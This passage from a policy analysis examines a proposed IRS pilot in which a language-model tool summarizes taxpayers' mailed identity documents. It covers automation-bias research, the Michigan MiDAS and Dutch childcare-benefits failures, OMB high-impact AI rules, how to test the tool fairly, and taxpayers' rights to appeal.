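- They won't add as many mistakes of their own as they correct.

If all four premises hold, taxpayers are better off than they would be if the tool's file settled the case. The studies of model-written summaries strongly support the first premise. Whether employees correct the errors they notice depends on their authority and the consequences they face for disagreeing. The last premise is plausible, although an employee could reject a genuine wage statement as a forgery. Most of the dispute is about whether employees will notice errors.

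The objection comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, describes two forms of it in areas such as aviation, one in which people act on a system's wrong advice and another in which they overlook problems the system fails to flag. The second form is the worry here, because a summary that leaves out the nurse's note gives the employee no reason to suspect a problem.

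The same review describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people did a labeling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favorable view of AI. Labeling is very different from casework, but the finding about effort should worry anyone designing the IRS's screens, because some employees will keep the hold if keeping it takes one click and disputing the summary takes a written explanation.

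Evidence on professionals reviewing AI-written text comes from medicine. Biro and colleagues (2025), whose results Fox and colleagues report, planted mistakes in AI-drafted messages to patients and had physicians review the messages. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and roughly the same share of the factual errors. An employee deciding a case may take more care than a doctor approving a message, but these physicians missed most of the mistakes despite being trained in the field.

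The physicians were no worse at catching omissions than at catching other errors, which is somewhat encouraging. The checking models that Fox and colleagues tested were much worse at catching omissions, so people and models may be useful for different checks. The IRS could have a second model look for invented facts and ask employees to focus on finding missing ones. This is only a suggestion, because Fox and colleagues caution that the two studies used different tasks.

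Other research found less evidence of automation bias when experts did realistic work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Of the nine, five used online crowdworkers on tasks they had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Three had experts do something close to their real work and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias had experts do realistic tasks.

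IRS employees are experts doing their real work, so the experiments with crowdworkers probably overstate the problem. But according to the survey, crowdworkers rush because they want to finish as many tasks as possible. An employee with a daily target and a long queue has some of the same incentive, so time pressure matters at least as much as expertise.

The Home Office's asylum trial comes closest to the IRS's plan, but it didn't test whether caseworkers would catch bad summaries, because specialists had removed those first.

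Defenders of the tool can rightly reply that tired employees working alone also make mistakes. An employee on the fortieth envelope of the day could easily miss the nurse's note even with the page in hand, and the physicians in the studies of medical summaries left things out of their own records too. If the tool and the employee together miss less than the employee alone does now, taxpayers gain even if the employee is a fairly poor check on the tool.

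That reply is a good defense of using the tool, but it doesn't show that the employee is much of a safeguard. Different clerks also make different mistakes, while a tool that leaves out handwritten notes may do so in thousands of cases. But once someone finds such a fault, the IRS can fix it everywhere at once, which it can't do with clerks' tiredness.

### How many omissions would get through

As a made-up example, suppose the tool prepares 100,000 case files and 4% of them, or 4,000, omit something decisive, such as the only document that proves who the filer is. If employees catch half of these omissions, they decide the other 2,000 cases on incomplete evidence. In general, the number of such cases is *N* × *o* × (1 − *c*), where *N* is the number of files, *o* is the share with a decisive omission and *c* is the share of omissions that employees catch.

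The share of omissions employees catch depends on how often they open the original pages. Suppose they catch 90% when they open them and 20% when they read only the summary, which might reveal an omission if, for example, it mentions four enclosures but lists three. To catch half overall, they would have to open the pages in about 43% of cases.

| Share of cases in which employees open the pages | Omissions caught | Cases decided on incomplete evidence |
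|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 3,200 |
| 20% | 34% | 2,640 |
| 43% | 50% | 2,000 |
| All | 90% | 400 |

If employees got less time per case and opened the original pages in 20% of cases instead of 43%, another 640 taxpayers would get a decision on incomplete evidence. Giving every employee access to those pages would change nothing if they were too busy to open them. If employees had the same catch rate as Biro's physicians, roughly 2,700 to 3,000 taxpayers would get a decision on incomplete evidence.

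The table's figures apply if employees open pages more or less at random, but they could catch more omissions by choosing which files to check. A missing proof makes a reply look incomplete, so most of the harmful omissions should be in files that point toward keeping the hold. Suppose 30,000 of the files point that way and contain 3,600 of the 4,000 omissions. If employees opened the pages in all of those files and no others, they would miss 360 omissions there and 320 of the 400 elsewhere, or 680 in all. If they opened the same number of files at random, they would miss 2,360.

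At ten minutes a file, reading the pages in those 30,000 cases would take 5,000 hours. Reading the other 70,000 as well would take almost 11,700 more hours and lower the number only from 680 to 400, or about 42 hours for each additional omission caught. So requiring employees to read the originals before deciding against a taxpayer would give most of the benefit with less than a third of the reading. It would favor honest filers over the Treasury, though, because the 320 omissions left uncaught in the other files would often be signs of fraud.

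The same arithmetic applies to the argument about tired clerks. If employees working without the tool miss something decisive in 3% of replies, they decide 3,000 cases on incomplete evidence, and the tool reduces that to 2,000. If they miss something in only 1%, the tool doubles the number from 1,000 to 2,000. Whether the tool helps therefore depends on the employees' error rate without it, which the IRS hasn't published.

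### Michigan's MiDAS system

Michigan's experience allows a rough comparison of decisions made with and without people. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to find fraud by people claiming benefits. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* describes how the system worked.

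When an employer's records conflicted with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If no answer came within 10 days online or 14 days by mail, the system issued a finding of fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant denied giving false information on purpose. MiDAS then sent out the notices and, if the claimant didn't pay, had their tax refunds seized. One plaintiff who hadn't answered a questionnaire owed $7,095 in benefits plus a penalty of $28,380. Another, who had moved, said the questionnaires went to her old address.

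The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results:

| Who decided | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

News stories often give the computer's error rate as 93%, and Dale (2023), then the agency's director, used that figure in a letter. It seems to come from an early review of only some of the cases, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The 85% figure is better because it covers all the computer-decided cases in the review. Most claimants whose cases were reversed had still been overpaid, but they hadn't intended to commit fraud, and MiDAS couldn't determine intent.

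The agency didn't assign cases to investigators at random, so we can't conclude that people halved the error rate. Investigators may have received the cases with more information, since these also involved contact with the claimant, according to *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). Even with that contact, the agency later withdrew about 9,900 fraud findings from investigators' cases.

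The reasons for those reversals matter more than the rate. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the agency's breakdown partway through the review. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, which made people appear to have worked in weeks when they hadn't. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. Reversals for all other reasons came to only about 13% of the investigators' cases reviewed by then. An investigator could therefore have read everything carefully, followed the agency's rule and still accused an innocent person. Employees need a sound rule to weigh the evidence against, and they rarely have the authority to change the rules.

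According to the court, staff who decided fraud cases could use the same "logic trees" as the computer. An employee who did so was just carrying out the program by hand. The agency also had trouble establishing afterwards who had decided. Its witness attributed one plaintiff's fraud findings to an examiner, but the system's log marked the steps as automatic and recorded them seconds apart, late in the evening.

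A consultant had advised the agency to have MiDAS recommend decisions and examiners review them. An examiner who agreed could proceed, but one who disagreed would need a manager's approval. That approval might stop a careless or corrupt release of money, but it makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, and people in the labeling experiment let more errors through under that condition. Sending managers an equal share of the agreements would remove the difference. The same consultant also wanted to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud, so examiners would have faced pressure from two sources.

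The agency stopped making automated fraud decisions in August 2015, and Michigan later outlawed fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. A $20 million settlement with claimants received final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

Clifford's tool would have a far smaller role than MiDAS, which found the discrepancy, decided the case and collected the money. The tool would start after a return is flagged and stop before the decision, and a wrong decision at that point delays a refund instead of imposing a penalty. Its language model could also pass on what the nurse actually wrote, whereas MiDAS reduced people's explanations to multiple-choice answers. But if the IRS's instructions for identity checks contained a mistake like MiDAS's wage averaging, neither the tool nor the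 employee would be likely to correct it.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

In the Netherlands, employees made every decision, and the outcome was still a disaster for many families. The Dutch tax authorities pay childcare benefits in advance and recover any excess later. From April 2013 to November 2019, they used a risk model each month to select childcare and rent benefit applications likely to contain errors.

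The model never decided whether anyone was entitled to a benefit. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), an official study, reports that the model selected nearly 93,000 applications for employees to review, and that 60% to 70% of these ended with a benefit reduced or stopped. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that the employees could not see why the model had given an application its score. Not having Dutch nationality was one factor that raised the score, and the authority judged this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

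The rules the employees applied were harsh. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the authorities to demand back everything a family had received. They labeled some parents as deliberate or grossly negligent just because they owed more than €3,000, and parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer. The tax authorities also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of detecting fraud. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in 2021. The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concluded that the state had treated people who made small mistakes as fraudsters, and blamed budget cuts and "perverse incentives" among other causes.

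The official study found no sign that employees treated the model's selections more harshly than other files, as they might if automation bias led them to defer to a high score. It compared 1,200 files selected by the model with 1,200 from other checks. Employees phoned the applicant or a third party, such as a childcare provider, in 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others. By law, they had to send a reminder before stopping a benefit for lack of information. Among childcare cases with no full reply, they sent one in 71 of 221 of the model's cases and only 14 of 197 of the others. Employees evidently neglected the applicant's side whether or not a model had picked the file.

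However, the study can't rule out automation bias. It drew equal numbers of files for each outcome, so it couldn't show whether employees cut benefits more often in cases the model selected. The comparison files also carried a high-risk label, from another selection method or from an employee, and one of the two comparison groups was unsuitable. The study also didn't assess whether any decision was right, but it reports that in the childcare cases the model selected, the authorities granted 46 of the 67 objections and requests for revision.

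The model probably accounts for a minority of the affair's victims. About 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people it selected are officially recognized as victims, while tens of thousands are recognized overall. That total is in doubt because the newspaper NRC reported that the government had compensated at least 20,000 parents who weren't victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

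The Dutch model chose the files, as the IRS's filters already do, whereas Clifford's tool would prepare them. Employees in the two systems are therefore likely to lack different information. A Dutch employee had the parents' papers but didn't know why the model had picked the case. An IRS employee with only a case file might know exactly why the return was on hold but never see the nurse's note.

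## Whether federal AI rules cover the tool, and what would show that it works

Federal rules give agencies extra duties when their AI strongly influences decisions about people. These rules probably cover Clifford's tool if employees decide mostly from its case files, but not if they decide from the taxpayer's own pages. The IRS doesn't appear to have published its view. Agencies must test such AI but can choose their own standard for passing, so even full compliance wouldn't prove that the tool works.

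### The "principal basis" test

The main rules are in M-25-21, a 2025 memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The IRS wrote these rules into section 10.24.1 of its manual in February 2026 and added some of its own.

Under both documents, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include people's rights, their privacy, and their access to government programs and to critical government resources or services.

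OMB's list of definitions doesn't include "principal basis", but the "a" in "a principal basis" means that a decision can have more than one. Under the memo, AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so Clifford's promise that employees will make the judgments doesn't settle whether the tool is high-impact. FAS, a science policy group, notes that Biden administration guidance used "principal basis" to define "rights-impacting" AI.

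Both documents also list uses that officials must presume to be high-impact. Three of those in the IRS manual could apply to Clifford's tool:

- detecting fraudulent use, or attempted use, of government services
- translating for an interaction that directly informs an agency decision
- informing or influencing whether the IRS audits a taxpayer, or which parts of a return it audits

The IRS added the audit item itself, and it is broader than the general test because AI can influence an audit without being a principal basis for it. Suppose the tool notes in an identity-check file that the withholding on a filer's return doesn't match her wage statement. If that note leads to an audit, the tool has influenced it, even though nobody was using it to select returns.

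The official accountable for the tool may conclude that it isn't high-impact despite the presumption, but must document the reasons. A team from several IRS offices then reviews the conclusion, and a board that oversees data and analytics makes the final decision.

The same official also decides whether the tool falls into one of the presumed categories, which is a weak point in this process. An official who saw the tool as purely clerical might never trigger the review. The manual generally gives this role to an executive or manager responsible for the tool's results, so the official could well be Clifford or someone who reports to him.

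### Whether a case file is a principal basis

An employee who reads only the summary of the nurse's reply has no other evidence from her. If the summary omits her note about changing banks and the employee keeps the hold on her refund, the summary is clearly a principal basis for that decision. The effect on her is material because she goes without the money.

The translation item fits some replies even more closely. If an employee can't read a filer's letter in Spanish, the tool's English translation directly informs the decision, even if the rest of the tool's work is clerical.

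Treasury has already classified an IRS tool with a similar division of labor between AI and staff as high-impact, FedScoop reported. That agentic tool checks cloud infrastructure, and it received the label even though its inventory entry describes "human-in-the-loop accountability at all levels". The Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general also treated staff use of AI chat tools as high-impact and criticized the department for managing the risks poorly, according to another FedScoop story. Neither example binds the IRS, and faulty cloud systems or medical advice can do more damage than a late refund.

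There is also a reasonable case that the tool is not high-impact. It works on returns that the IRS has already flagged, so it arguably doesn't detect fraud. The IRS manual's glossary also says that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being high-impact itself, as long as its output isn't a principal basis for the decision. If an employee examines the nurse's license and wage statement, those documents are the basis, and the summary has only helped the employee find them, much as a scanner might.

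A defender could also make the weaker argument that a refund isn't a "critical government resource", because much of it is the taxpayer's own money and a hold only delays it. But refundable credits such as the Earned Income Tax Credit are government benefits, and a hold can last indefinitely if the filer never proves their identity.

The two sides describe different ways of using the tool, so whether the rules cover it depends on how often employees open the original pages, which the IRS could measure from its software's logs. The IRS will have trouble claiming both that the tool saves a lot of reading and that the summaries aren't a principal basis for decisions.

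The IRS has to classify the tool before it knows how employees with heavy workloads will use it. Classifying it as high-impact is safer, because wrongly leaving it out of that category would remove safeguards from taxpayers who can't see how the IRS handled their mail, which is worse than some unnecessary paperwork and delay.

### The seven practices and the exemption for pilots

High-impact AI must meet seven minimum practices. The right-hand column applies OMB's requirements to Clifford's tool.

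| Practice | What it would involve here |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Trying the tool under realistic conditions and planning for the risks |
| AI impact assessment | Documenting the purpose, benefits, data, possible harms and costs, with a review by someone who didn't help develop the tool |
| Ongoing monitoring | Looking for new errors when the mail, the software or the manual changes |
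| Training | Teaching employees how to interpret case files and manage their risks |
| Human oversight | Making people accountable and, where practicable, adding a fail-safe |
| Remedies or appeals | Giving affected taxpayers a timely human review and, when appropriate, an appeal |
| Feedback | Letting employees and the public comment on the tool |

Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply. Treasury's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would raise the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but Treasury can't delegate that power to the IRS.

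Pilots have an easier route. OMB exempts them from the seven practices on four conditions:

- The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer has certified it, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- When possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
- The agency still applies the practices where practicable.

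The IRS manual gives the agency's own data board the final decision on certification, so a pilot can skip a practice without the Treasury approval that a waiver requires. No public record shows whether Clifford's pilot has asked for certification. It may not need to if the tool runs only on closed or invented cases, because nobody would then make a decision based on its output.

The opt-out condition is hard to apply to mail. Employees interact with the tool, but it isn't clear that the nurse does when software reads her letter. If she does, the IRS could explain how to opt out in the letter it already sends her. But a thief would get the same choice and could avoid whichever method seemed better at catching forgeries.

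"Limited duration" matters because the word "pilot" can justify lighter supervision for a long time. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that until June 2025, managers considered the live chat that IRS collection staff use to answer some taxpayers a pilot. They reviewed the employees' work only in ways that couldn't count toward appraisals, although no agency-wide policy prevented ordinary reviews. A clear end date for Clifford's pilot would reduce the risk of similarly prolonged light supervision.

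The manual's limits on generative AI (AI that produces text or other content) apply whether or not a tool is high-impact. Employees may use only approved systems and may not put taxpayers' information into unauthorized ones. They must be open about their use of AI, and the IRS must give them a way to report problems. They may not use AI output in government business without "direct human review to confirm the veracity of the information".

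That last rule is the most important one for the nurse, because nobody can confirm a summary of her eleven pages without seeing the pages. The rule therefore seems to require that employees have the originals, but Clifford's account doesn't make clear whether they do. An employee could also follow the rule by confirming that every sentence in the summary is true and still miss the note that the tool left out.

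### Whether the pilot is in an inventory

The manual requires an inventory entry for nearly every AI use from the "pre-deployment" stage onward, and it names pilots specifically. Since Clifford's pilot is already in development, the IRS's internal inventory should include it.

The public can't check the internal inventory, and nothing in FedScoop's account of the latest public inventory matches the tool. GAO (2026) published details of 57 IRS uses of AI, but that list dates from June 2025, 17 months before Clifford spoke. If Treasury keeps to its schedule, the next public inventory should come out in early 2027.

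The pilot could be missing from that one too. The IRS may withhold sensitive uses, and it might argue that describing the tool would help thieves. Agencies may also report some common commercial products in bulk. However, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires individual reporting of every high-impact use. The IRS manual also rules out bulk reporting for products that the agency has substantially customized, and a tool for building fraud cases would almost certainly be substantially customized.

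The high-impact decision could also become public outside the inventory, because OMB tells agencies to release a summary of each determination and waiver, with the reasons, as far as law and policy allow. If the IRS buys the tool from a company, project teams are also supposed to disclose in the solicitation whether the planned use is high-impact, according to the manual. That disclosure could come before the inventory is published.

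### How well the IRS keeps the rules

The IRS often enters AI uses late even in its internal inventory. The inventory held 126 active uses in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, according to GAO. Of the uses that the IRS began before August 2022, 43 didn't appear until 2023 or later. A project to identify possible insider threats began in November 2022 but didn't appear until June 2025. Changing federal requirements explain some of the delays.

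More than a quarter of the entries didn't explain how the AI would benefit the agency. This matters for Clifford's promise because the IRS can't show that a tool succeeded if nobody wrote down what it was supposed to achieve. The agency accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to improve quality checks on the inventory.

Staff losses will make the repairs harder. The IRS's research and analytics unit, which produces the inventory, told GAO that it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time. The IRS had no plan to fill its skills gaps.

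In September 2026, TIGTA reported on how the IRS manages the risks of high-impact AI. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that TIGTA's auditors examined five uses and found testing documents for only one. Managers said the IRS had checked the data for its AI uses but hadn't made documentation a priority. The other four uses may therefore have been tested, and five is a small sample. But without documents, an independent reviewer can't tell a thorough check from a cursory one.

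The IRS agreed to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact AI "as of November 2026", which could mean finishing them by November or assessing whatever was in use at that date. Either way, OMB's deadline had passed in April. There seems to be no public confirmation that the IRS has finished. The commitment probably doesn't extend to Clifford's pilot, since it covers deployed AI.

MeriTalk reported that the Agriculture Department also missed the April deadline for the minimum practices. This makes the IRS's record look less unusual, but it doesn't make that record any better for taxpayers.

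The IRS's experience with its chatbots is a more direct warning about measuring success. Bramwell reported that in June 2026, TIGTA found the agency's performance data on chatbots already serving the public was unreliable, so the IRS couldn't easily tell whether they worked. TIGTA recommended that the agency develop a way to gauge their accuracy, according to *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says* (Glover, 2026).

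In May 2025, TIGTA found that many audits chosen by the IRS's selection models ended with no change to the tax owed, and that the agency could make better use of audit results in its AI models, according to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes. Audits produce results as a normal part of the work, but nobody routinely records what a summary left out, so the IRS would have to collect that information deliberately.

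### What a fair test would compare

Clifford said the IRS will extend the tool once it is "tested and proven to be successful". OMB's rules require tests to reflect expected real-world outcomes, but they don't set a threshold for success or require a comparison group. An agency may also support the expected benefit with qualitative analysis. The IRS could therefore comply with a modest trial and some favorable comments from employees.

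A fair test would assign replies to the tool at random. Otherwise, managers might start by giving it the tidiest ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tidy reply takes 20 minutes and a messy one takes 60, with or without the tool. If 80% of the tool's replies are tidy but only 40% of the others are, the tool's replies will average 28 minutes and the others 44. The tool would appear to cut handling time by more than a third, even though it saved no time.

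In one group, an employee would read the reply and decide the case, as now. In another, an employee would decide using a file built by the tool, with access to the pages. A useful third group would have one employee build the file and another decide. If cases went badly in both the second and third groups, the problem would probably be that the job was split, and a better model wouldn't fix that.

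The IRS would need at least four measures:

| Measure | How to count it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive omissions | Reviewers list the important facts in the pages, then look for them in the file | Reviewers who see the file first may overlook the same facts |
| Wrong holds | Honest filers whose returns stay on hold after the decision | Releasing every return would reduce the count to zero |
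| Missed fraud | Released returns that turn out to be identity theft | Some victims take a year or more to find out |
| Days to resolution | Time from the reply's arrival to the final outcome, including cases still open | Finishing the easy cases first makes the average look better |

The IRS should measure wrong holds and missed fraud together, because it is easy to reduce one by increasing the other. For example, a tool that fetched the IRS's own copy of last year's return would get the nurse her refund sooner, but it would do the same for a thief. Before the test, the IRS should decide how much additional fraud, if any, it would accept missing in order to have fewer wrong holds. If it waited for the results, it could choose whichever measure made the tool look good.

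The right answer in each case is hard to establish. Experienced employees could review the originals without knowing which group a case came from, but some cases would remain uncertain, particularly when a filer gives up. The IRS could supplement the real cases with invented replies whose correct outcome it knows, including convincing forgeries.

If replies from all the groups share a queue, time saved on the tool's cases also shortens the wait for other cases, so the groups might show the same waiting times even though the tool had helped them all. To measure this effect, the IRS would have to assign the tool to whole teams at random and keep each team's queue separate.

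Before a trial in which employees decide real cases with the tool's files, the IRS could run two cheaper tests. It could first run the tool on closed cases, although employees destroy many of the papers afterwards, so this depends on whether scans survive. Old decisions can also be wrong, and a tool that matched them all would repeat their mistakes. The agency could then run the tool on new mail without showing employees the results. Both tests would reveal omissions without putting refunds at risk, but the trial would still be needed to show whether employees notice those omissions.

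The Home Office's asylum trial shows why the test must use the tool as employees would receive it. Specialists removed the bad summaries first, so the trial measured the software plus specialist screening, which costs more than the software alone. If the IRS screened the output in its pilot the same way, it would have to keep screening after deployment or run another test.

### Why 300 cases without an error aren't enough

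Suppose the IRS checks 300 of the tool's files, chosen at random, and finds no decisive omission. A tool that makes such an omission in one of every 100 files would still pass this test about 5% of the time.

If the true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance that *n* files in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1% and 300 files, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Statisticians usually rule out a rate if it would give the observed result less than 5% of the time. So 300 clean files rule out error rates above about 1%, but lower rates remain possible, since a tool with an error rate of 0.5% would produce 300 clean files 22% of the time.

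A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. After *n* cases with no errors, the highest plausible error rate is about 3/*n*.

| Clean files in a row | Highest plausible error rate | Errors at that rate in 100,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

A single error among the 300 files would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers notice every omission. If they notice only a fraction *d* of them, the limit rises to roughly 3/(*n* × *d*). For 300 files in which reviewers find no omissions, the limit is 2% if they notice half, and between 3% and 4% if they notice only a quarter to a third, as Biro's physicians did.

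The overall error rate can be low even when the rate for a particular group is high. If 15 of the 300 replies are in Spanish and all 15 files are clean, the error rate for Spanish replies could still be as high as 18%. The IRS should test extra replies of the kinds most likely to cause errors, such as handwritten letters and faint faxes, and report those results separately. After the test, thieves can also change what they send to exploit whatever the tool misses.

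Comparing the tool with employees takes even more cases. Suppose employees currently keep 4% of honest filers on hold by mistake, and the tool would reduce that to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the IRS would need about 5,300 honest filers in each group. If the tool halved the rate to 2%, about 1,100 in each would be enough. The program flagged 2.6 million returns in one season, so samples of this size may be feasible, although the IRS hasn't published how many filers reply by mail.

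A good result would apply only to the version and task that the IRS tested. OMB defines a "significant modification" as a change to the AI or its use that makes earlier evaluations misleading. A new language model could qualify, and using the tool on another kind of case almost certainly would. Even if the tool handled 3,000 identity-check files without error, that would be weak evidence about how it would perform on audits by mail, where the documents are less standardized.

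## The taxpayer's rights to be heard, to appeal and to confidentiality

Even a tool that does well in tests will leave important information out of some files, and a taxpayer whose refund is on hold has few ways to make the IRS correct the mistake. She can try again to prove her identity, ask the Taxpayer Advocate Service for help, or sue for the refund after six months. She generally can't go to the U.S. Tax Court, which handles nearly all tax litigation.

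### Which rights courts enforce

Section 7803(a)(3) of the tax code lists ten rights, which together make up the Taxpayer Bill of Rights. Four of them bear directly on the tool:

- the right to be informed
- the right to challenge the IRS's position and be heard
- the right to appeal an IRS decision in an independent forum
- the right to confidentiality

Congress introduced the list of ten rights by telling the Commissioner to ensure that IRS employees know and respect taxpayers' rights "as afforded by other provisions of this title". A taxpayer who wants a court to enforce one of the ten therefore usually has to find another section of the code that creates it.

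Facebook tested this in a dispute over property that the IRS believed the company had undervalued by about $7 billion. In *Facebook, Inc. v. IRS*, heard in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company argued that the section gave it an enforceable right to take the dispute to the IRS's Office of Appeals, but it lost in 2018. According to Procedurally Taxing's *Facebook Loses Challenge in District Court*, the court reasoned that the section gives the Commissioner duties, such as training employees, and creates no new rights.

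The Tax Court took a similar view of an earlier list of the same ten rights, which the IRS had published in 2014. Maria Moya had asked the agency to move her audit from Las Vegas to Santa Cruz and complained that it never answered her questions. In *Maria Ivon Moya v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, Halpern (2019) held that the list added nothing to her existing rights. Even if her complaints were true, she still owed about $26,800 in tax over three years. The Tax Court hears the evidence afresh and generally doesn't examine how the IRS reached its conclusion. The judge had invited Moya to present evidence about her deductions, and she declined.

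This approach can help someone whose evidence the tool left out. If the nurse's case ever reached a judge who heard it afresh, she could submit her note about changing banks, and the summary's omission wouldn't matter. But she would have to reach a court first, and she would get nothing for the omission itself.

Some scholars think the courts are wrong. Greenstein (2019), in *Rights, Remedies, and Justice*, argues that taxpayers have an implied right to sue under the section and that judges should work out a suitable remedy in each case. This would make the right to be heard much stronger, but taxpayers would have to decide whether to sue without knowing what they could win.

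The Internal Revenue Code protects confidentiality directly. Section 6103 forbids disclosure, and section 7431 lets taxpayers sue for damages of at least $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure. A taxpayer therefore has a much clearer claim if the IRS leaks a document, such as her lease, than if it ignores the document.

### A hold compared with a formal decision

In a June tax tip, the IRS (2026) said that taxpayers may send documents "in response to formal or proposed actions" and have the agency consider them promptly and fairly. The tip's examples are math errors, audits and the collection of tax debts. Thornhill's Contestability left open whether an identity hold counts as a formal or proposed action. A hold looks formal to the person who gets the letter, since the IRS asks for proof and keeps the money until it is satisfied, but the agency hasn't yet proposed any change to the return.

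Whether the right to be heard applies to holds probably wouldn't matter much in court, given the Facebook and Moya decisions, but it could matter inside the IRS. The agency's AI policy forbids uses that violate the ten taxpayer rights. If the right does apply, using a tool that regularly overlooked people's documents would break that policy.

The differences in formal remedies are clearer:

| | Refund on hold for an identity check | Formal disallowance of a refund claim | Notice of deficiency |
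|---|---|---|---|
| The IRS's position | It doesn't yet know who filed | It won't pay some or all of the refund | The taxpayer owes more tax |
| Usual next step | Prove identity | Ask the Office of Appeals for a review | Petition the Tax Court |
| Which court | District court or Court of Federal Claims | District court or Court of Federal Claims | Tax Court, before paying |
| When she can go to court | Six months after claiming the refund | Within two years of the disallowance | Within 90 days, or 150 for an address abroad |

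A notice of deficiency is the worst of the three for the taxpayer, but it gives the easiest access to a judge. The Tax Court charges a $60 filing fee, its procedures are fairly informal, and its judges specialize in tax. In its annual proposals to Congress, the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026) reports that the Tax Court handled about 97% of tax litigation in fiscal year 2024.

People who only want a refund can't use it. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024) gives the example of a taxpayer who pays $15,000, discovers that the correct amount was $11,000 and asks for $4,000 back. If the IRS refuses, the taxpayer has to sue in one of the other courts, because the agency isn't asking for more tax and so there is no deficiency. The nurse is in much the same position.

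Her original return would normally count as a claim for the refund, so she could sue six months after filing it, even if the IRS hadn't made a decision. The government could answer that it doesn't know whether the return is hers, so she would still have to prove her identity in court. A refund suit is more formal than a Tax Court case and generally requires a lawyer, whose fees could easily exceed a $3,000 refund.

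The IRS has no legal deadline for acting on a refund claim. It generally owes interest if it takes more than 45 days after receiving a valid claim, but this puts little pressure on it. At an illustrative rate of 7%, the interest on $3,000 is about $17 a month. The Advocate wants Congress to require the IRS to act within a year or pay two percentage points more interest. The higher rate would add only $5 a month for this taxpayer, so the deadline would probably help her more.

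A formal disallowance can leave a taxpayer better off than an indefinite hold, because the IRS has to explain it and she can then seek a review. But the explanations are often poor. The Advocate's staff checked 100 disallowance letters and found that 30 omitted essential information about appeals, lawsuits or extending the deadline to sue. A taxpayer who doesn't know why the IRS refused her claim may also send more documents that are irrelevant.

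For most honest filers, the quickest remedy is still to prove who they are. According to IRS instructions from June 2026, even when the IRS has treated a return as identity theft because nobody answered its letter, it can reverse this once the taxpayer verifies her identity and the return. That helps taxpayers who never got the letter, but not those who keep sending the right document to an office that keeps missing it.

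She could then turn to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, which helps people who are in financial difficulty or whose problems the IRS hasn't resolved properly through its normal channels. The IRS instructions for the Taxpayer Protection Program mention the service, along with clinics that help people on low incomes for little or no charge. But Moya told the court that the service couldn't help her because there was "absolutely nothing in my file". If the IRS destroys the nurse's pages and keeps only a bad summary, an advocate would have the same incomplete account as the employee who decided the case.

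### What the IRS would have to keep

To show that the tool left something out, someone has to compare the pages the taxpayer sent with the summary the employee received. The tool's version and log would help explain the mistake and find other cases like it.

| Record | What it could show | What the public rules provide |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages or scans | What the taxpayer sent | Employees destroy many of the papers afterwards; how long the pilot keeps scans is unknown |
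| Summary | What the tool told the employee | No published rule specific to the pilot |
| Tool's version | Whether other cases went through the same software | Documentation on each AI use lasts for the life of that use plus three years |
| Log | What the model received and which steps it took | Prompt logs last one year |

The documentation in the third row describes the tool in general. It would help the nurse only if her file recorded which version had handled her reply. The agency keeps test logs only until newer ones replace them, so the results for that version might be gone too.

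These disputes can last much longer than one year. Suppose the tool reads the nurse's reply on 10 April 2027 and the IRS formally disallows her refund on 1 March 2028. She has until 1 March 2030 to sue. If the agency deletes the prompt log on schedule, it disappears about six weeks after the disallowance and nearly two years before her deadline.

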